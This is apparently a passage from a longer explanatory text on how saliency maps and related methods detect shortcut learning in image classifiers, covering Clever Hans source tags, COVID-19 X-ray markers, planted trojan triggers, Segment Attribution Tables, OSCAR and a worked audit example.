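Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, described a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in an image without a deep network, with a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object.

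The two classifiers' test scores were too similar to reveal a shortcut. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with horses above the others, was 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 percent for the network. But the network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a source tag, a line of copyright text in the lower left corner. About 20 percent of the horse photographs had such a tag.

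Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits are much better evidence than the map because they show that the tag changes the classifier's output whether or not the picture contains a horse.

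The classifier's design helps explain the shortcut. The classifier describes several parts of the image separately, including each quarter, so text that is always in the lower left corner gets its own set of input features. The network had already learned to recognise similar animals from ImageNet, so it was less likely to rely on the tag.

#### Clustering the maps

Checking maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

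1. Compute an LRP map for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the maps.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4, for example, the jump after the fourth suggests four groups.
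5. Have a person inspect the groups.

For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, one group containing portrait-format photographs and the other landscape-format. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, so this result served as a check on SpRAy.

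SpRAy also found that the deep network had learned to use the borders added to aeroplane photographs. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue borders. The researchers had not noticed the network's reliance on them when inspecting maps of all 20 classes by hand. They confirmed this reliance by changing how they filled the borders, which strongly affected the network's output.

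### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what they learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones, mostly from figures in scientific publications. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore help a network separate positive from negative cases.

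The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. This suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but didn't show which ones. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed it too, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted only X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19 as positive.

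They looked for the shortcuts with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges, the diaphragm, and the laterality markers, which indicate the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the two sources.

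The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray, making the odds about 280 times smaller, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, making them about a million times larger.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might affect the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the marker. In the positive image, no random patch lowered the output more than the marker did (p = 1/1,001). In the negative image, four random patches raised it more (p = 5/1,001, or about 0.005). The marker clearly mattered, but other parts of the positive X-ray could have a larger effect when pasted into the negative one.

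The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive X-rays. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulder region of a negative X-ray to the top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57, again more than when they moved almost any random patch.

Besides using saliency maps, the researchers trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The model changed the lungs, the markers and the brightness of the image borders, which supports the idea that all three could help a classifier separate the sources.

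An external test, which uses images from other hospitals, can miss shortcuts that also work there. For example, networks could still predict the direction an X-ray was taken from when tested on such images. If direction is related to COVID-19 status in both the training and test hospitals, a classifier can use it and still do well on the external test.

Without such edits, a highlighted marker only suggests a shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as relevant parts of the lungs. The paper describes the wires, tubes and annotations only as possible shortcuts, which is appropriate when the evidence is a map.

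### Known and unknown shortcuts

In all these cases, the shortcut was visible and separate from what the classifier was supposed to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues, who developed the randomisation tests, examined a wider range of faults in 2020. They found that attribution methods could reveal reliance on a misleading background but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training images. In their user study, people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

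In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what shortcut to look for. They trained models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts, then tested saliency maps, concept-based explanations and methods that find influential training images. All three were ineffective at revealing unknown artefacts, particularly inconspicuous ones such as a blurred background. The saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artefact it did not use.

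False alarms can make a highlighted artefact weak evidence even when the method usually finds real shortcuts. Suppose 10 percent of models use a tag. A map highlights the tag in 90 percent of these models, but also in 30 percent of the models that don't use it. The probability that a model with a highlighted tag really uses it is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

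A known shortcut is easier to check because the user can pick images that contain it. Someone who doesn't know about the source tag has to come across it by chance. The table shows how likely they are to find it in maps of ten random horse photographs.

| Share of horse photographs with the tag | At least one tagged photograph | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 2% | 18% | 2% |

One highlighted tag could look like noise, but two might be enough to suggest a pattern. The user also has to recognise the highlighted feature as a shortcut. Text on a horse photograph is clearly irrelevant, but many people wouldn't know whether the diaphragm matters for diagnosing COVID-19.

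Diffuse shortcuts, such as blur or a colour cast over the whole picture, are even harder to find. Say a Grad-CAM map has 49 cells, and four of them show parts of a horse that each add 0.5 to the logit. If a tag in another cell adds 2, that cell is the brightest in the map. If a colour cast also adds 2 but its effect is spread evenly over all 49 cells, each cell gets only about 0.04. The horse then looks like the main evidence, although its total contribution is no larger than the colour cast's. Even if the map were evenly bright, the user couldn't tell from it whether the cause was colour, blur or something else.

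### Planted triggers

Casper and colleagues (2023) tested how well saliency maps locate a shortcut when its location is already known. They used networks with trojans, which are planted faults that make a network respond to a particular trigger in the image. They compared each image's saliency map with a correct map that had the value 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They scored each saliency map by the average absolute difference between the two, so lower scores were better.

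One study tested 16 attribution methods against an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except one almost never beat the blank map. The exception was a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had introduced a decade earlier.

This is less bad than it sounds, because a blank map scores well whenever the trigger is small. For example, the trigger might cover four of an image's 100 cells.

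| Map | Score on the four trigger cells | Score on the other 96 cells | Average difference from the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Trigger bright, faint noise elsewhere | 0.9 each | 0.05 each | 0.052 |
| One trigger cell only | 1 on one cell, 0 on three | 0 | 0.030 |

The second map scores worse than the blank one, although the trigger is 18 times as bright as everything else and most viewers would notice it immediately. Casper acknowledges that a map can be informative without matching the trigger's outline. Beating the blank map is also easy, since highlighting a single cell of the trigger is enough. The result is good evidence that the maps put a lot of score in the wrong places, but it doesn't show how often a person would fail to find the trigger.

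### Looking at test images instead

One could also look for shortcuts without maps, by checking which features in the test images go with which predictions. Casper argues that this would reveal the same things as saliency maps. Two studies partly support him. In the snow experiment, 12 of the 27 students had the right idea from the predictions alone. In the study of Peeky and Stretchy, people who saw a plain grid of images and predictions identified the relevant properties fairly well.

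The horse photographs are a better case for maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the source tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and they take this as clear evidence that observing a model's behaviour isn't enough. That goes too far, because few people may have been looking for such tags. But Ribeiro and colleagues mention a study of text classifiers in which people missed serious problems in the data even after looking at many of the classifier's mistakes.

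Ordinary test images may not reveal whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. If every tagged photograph in the test set shows a horse, "horse" is correct for all of them, and the predictions don't show whether the classifier used the horse or the tag. To find out, someone has to create an image with the tag but no horse. A saliency map that highlights the tag can suggest this test, which is an advantage over looking only at the predictions.

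So Casper's objection is strongest when the test set contains exceptions, such as a husky in snow, and weakest when the shortcut and the label always occur together. How much maps add in practice is an open question. A fair experiment would give two groups the same images, predictions and time, but give maps to only one. It would also let both groups edit the images, since that is how researchers confirmed the shortcuts above.

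### Combining maps from many images

#### Segment Attribution Tables

SpRAy groups maps by where the bright areas are, which is why the source tag ended up in two groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that a watermark in varying positions could be split into many groups. Its Segment Attribution Tables identify parts of an image by name instead of position. A segmentation model outlines the parts, such as "mane", "eyes" and "watermark", and the table records the average attribution score in each. The tables of many images can then be combined.

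The method of combining saliency scores across images affects whether a rare shortcut is visible. Suppose the eyes have a score of 0.2 in all 100 images, and a watermark has a score of 0.5 in the ten images that contain it. Averaging only over the images that contain a feature, which Hinns and Martens call relative aggregation, gives the watermark 0.5 and ranks it first. Averaging over all 100 images, which they call absolute aggregation, gives it 0.05 and ranks it behind the eyes. Relative aggregation is better for finding rare shortcuts, while absolute aggregation is better for showing which features usually matter.

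To test the tables, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra photographs. They varied the share of watermarked zebras across training sets. They then tested the networks on two versions of the test images, one without watermarks and one with a watermark on every image.

The tables showed that the watermark had a strong influence once at least 15 percent of the zebra photographs in training had one. This influence was hardly visible in the accuracy figures until the share exceeded 25 percent. At 25 percent, accuracy on the two test sets differed by only 3.6 points, although the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among the parts of the image. With more watermarks in training, the rank improved to about 1.5 and the difference in accuracy grew to 50 points. By then, the network labeled every image with a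 watermark "zebra" and every other image "horse".

This shows that saliency maps can reveal a shortcut before it causes many errors. But accuracy is a crude alternative to saliency maps, and comparing the logits with and without the watermark might have revealed the shortcut just as early. Hinns and Martens also gave the segmentation model the label "watermark" in advance, so the experiment involved a shortcut they already knew about.

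Their second test is closer to an ordinary audit. The researchers compared two networks trained to recognize six actions. The first network's training images showed the actions in typical settings, such as climbing on rock walls and fishing on water. The second network's training images also included less typical settings. The second network generally gave more weight to the person and less to the surroundings. But the researchers show results for three actions for each network, and the person was the most influential part in only one of these six cases. Even the less biased network may therefore have relied heavily on the background.

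#### OSCAR

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, look for shortcuts related to a particular attribute of the people in the images, such as their sex. Their method, OSCAR, can detect cues that people can't see. It compares three models:

- the model under investigation, which might predict hair colour from photographs of faces
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which hair colour and gender are roughly unrelated
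- a model that predicts gender from the same kind of photograph

OSCAR divides each image into regions and ranks them by their average attribution score. It then takes the median rank of each region over the test images, which gives one ranking per model. If the hair-colour model and the gender model rank the regions similarly, the hair-colour model may be using gender. But both models might highlight the face for ordinary reasons, so OSCAR uses a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the reference model can explain:

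$$\rho_{TS \cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TR}\,\rho_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{TR}^2)(1 - \rho_{SR}^2)}}$$

$T$ is the model under investigation, $S$ is the model that predicts the sensitive attribute, and $R$ is the reference model. Suppose $T$ and $S$ each have a correlation of 0.7 with $R$. If the correlation between $T$ and $S$ is 0.49, their partial correlation is zero, because their similarity to $R$ completely explains the correlation between them. If the correlation between $T$ and $S$ is 0.8, their partial correlation is about 0.61.

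Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had trained to take shortcuts. The hair-colour training set had 4,975 blonde women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blonde. They created the same kind of imbalance between sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and used a similarly unbalanced set of brain scans to predict Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97.

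When the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell below zero for hair colour and towards zero for the chest X-rays. They take this difference as a sign that the gender cues in faces are localised and the cues in X-rays are more diffuse. Their regional maps are consistent with this, but they acknowledge that they can't be certain.

Finding information about sex in a model's internal features would not show that the model uses it as a shortcut. A simple classifier could predict sex from the features of the unbalanced hair-colour model with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the score was still 0.972 for the balanced reference model. OSCAR's correlations distinguished the two models much better.

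The researchers also used the results to change the model's behaviour by reducing the weight of regions associated with gender and increasing the weight of regions associated with hair colour. The table shows accuracy for the group where it was lowest, for example blond men.

| Model and task | Before | After | After with shifted region scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hair colour | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
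| InceptionV3, hair colour | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The last column shows a control in which the region scores were moved to the wrong places. For hair colour, the correct scores did much better than the shifted ones, so OSCAR had found regions that mattered to the model. For chest X-rays, changing the weights hardly helped, which would make sense if the cues were spread across the image.

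OSCAR doesn't require anyone to recognise the shortcut, but someone has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it. The images also have to be aligned, so that the same region shows roughly the same part of the face or body. OSCAR could miss a watermark that appears in different corners of different images. Achara and colleagues describe the correlations as evidence of possible reliance on the attribute, and recommend using them alongside tests of accuracy.

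Their significance test may make the results look more significant than they are, because it shuffles the regions at random, as if each were independent of its neighbours. A ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map of a 224-pixel image has only 49 cells, but dividing the map into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 regions. Neighbouring blocks get similar scores because they come from the same cells, so the number of independent comparisons is much smaller than 196.

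### Auditing a suspected tag

Suppose saliency maps for a horse classifier often highlight a source tag in the lower left corner. The classifier outputs "horse" when its logit is above zero. To test whether it relies on the tag, an auditor takes 50 tagged horse photographs and 50 untagged car photographs, none of them from the training data. The auditor covers the tag in the horse photographs with matching grass or sand, and pastes the tag into the same corner of the car photographs. The table gives made-up average results.

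| Image | Horse logit |
|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 3.0 |
| Horse, tag removed | −1.0 |
| Horse with tag, another patch of the same size filled in | 2.8 |
| Car | −4.0 |
| Car with tag | 1.0 |
| Car with a blank strip of the same size and colour | −3.7 |

Removing the tag lowers the logit by 4, while filling in another patch lowers it by only 0.2. Adding the tag to a car photograph raises the logit by 5, while adding a blank strip raises it by only 0.3. Editing alone therefore can't explain the tag's effect, which is large enough to make the classifier call an average car a horse. The classifier also responds to something else in the horse photographs, since their logit without the tag is still 3 points higher than the logit for cars.

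Averages can hide differences between images, so the auditor should also report how often the answer changes. Suppose removing the tag changes the answer from "horse" to "not horse" in 60 percent of the tagged photographs. If 20 percent of all horse photographs have a tag, the classifier would miss another 12 percent of horses on a website that doesn't use such tags. This could be a serious problem even if the classifier is highly accurate on the original test set.

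Removing the tag isn't always enough to find a shortcut. A classifier that outputs "horse" when a picture contains either a horse or the tag, like the OR model, would still output "horse" after the tag was removed from a picture of a horse. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car would reveal the shortcut. But that test can miss a classifier that uses the tag only when the picture also contains an animal, so the auditor should paste the tag onto pictures of cows as well as cars.

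Further edits can show which property of the tag matters. The auditor can change the words while keeping the font, blur the text, or move the tag to another corner. If the tag affects the prediction only in the lower left corner, a test that places tags at random would underestimate the model's reliance on it.

If the developers then remove the tags from the training data and train a new model, they should test it on the same edited images and examine new saliency maps. The new model may rely on another shortcut, such as the hurdles that appear in many of the horse photographs.
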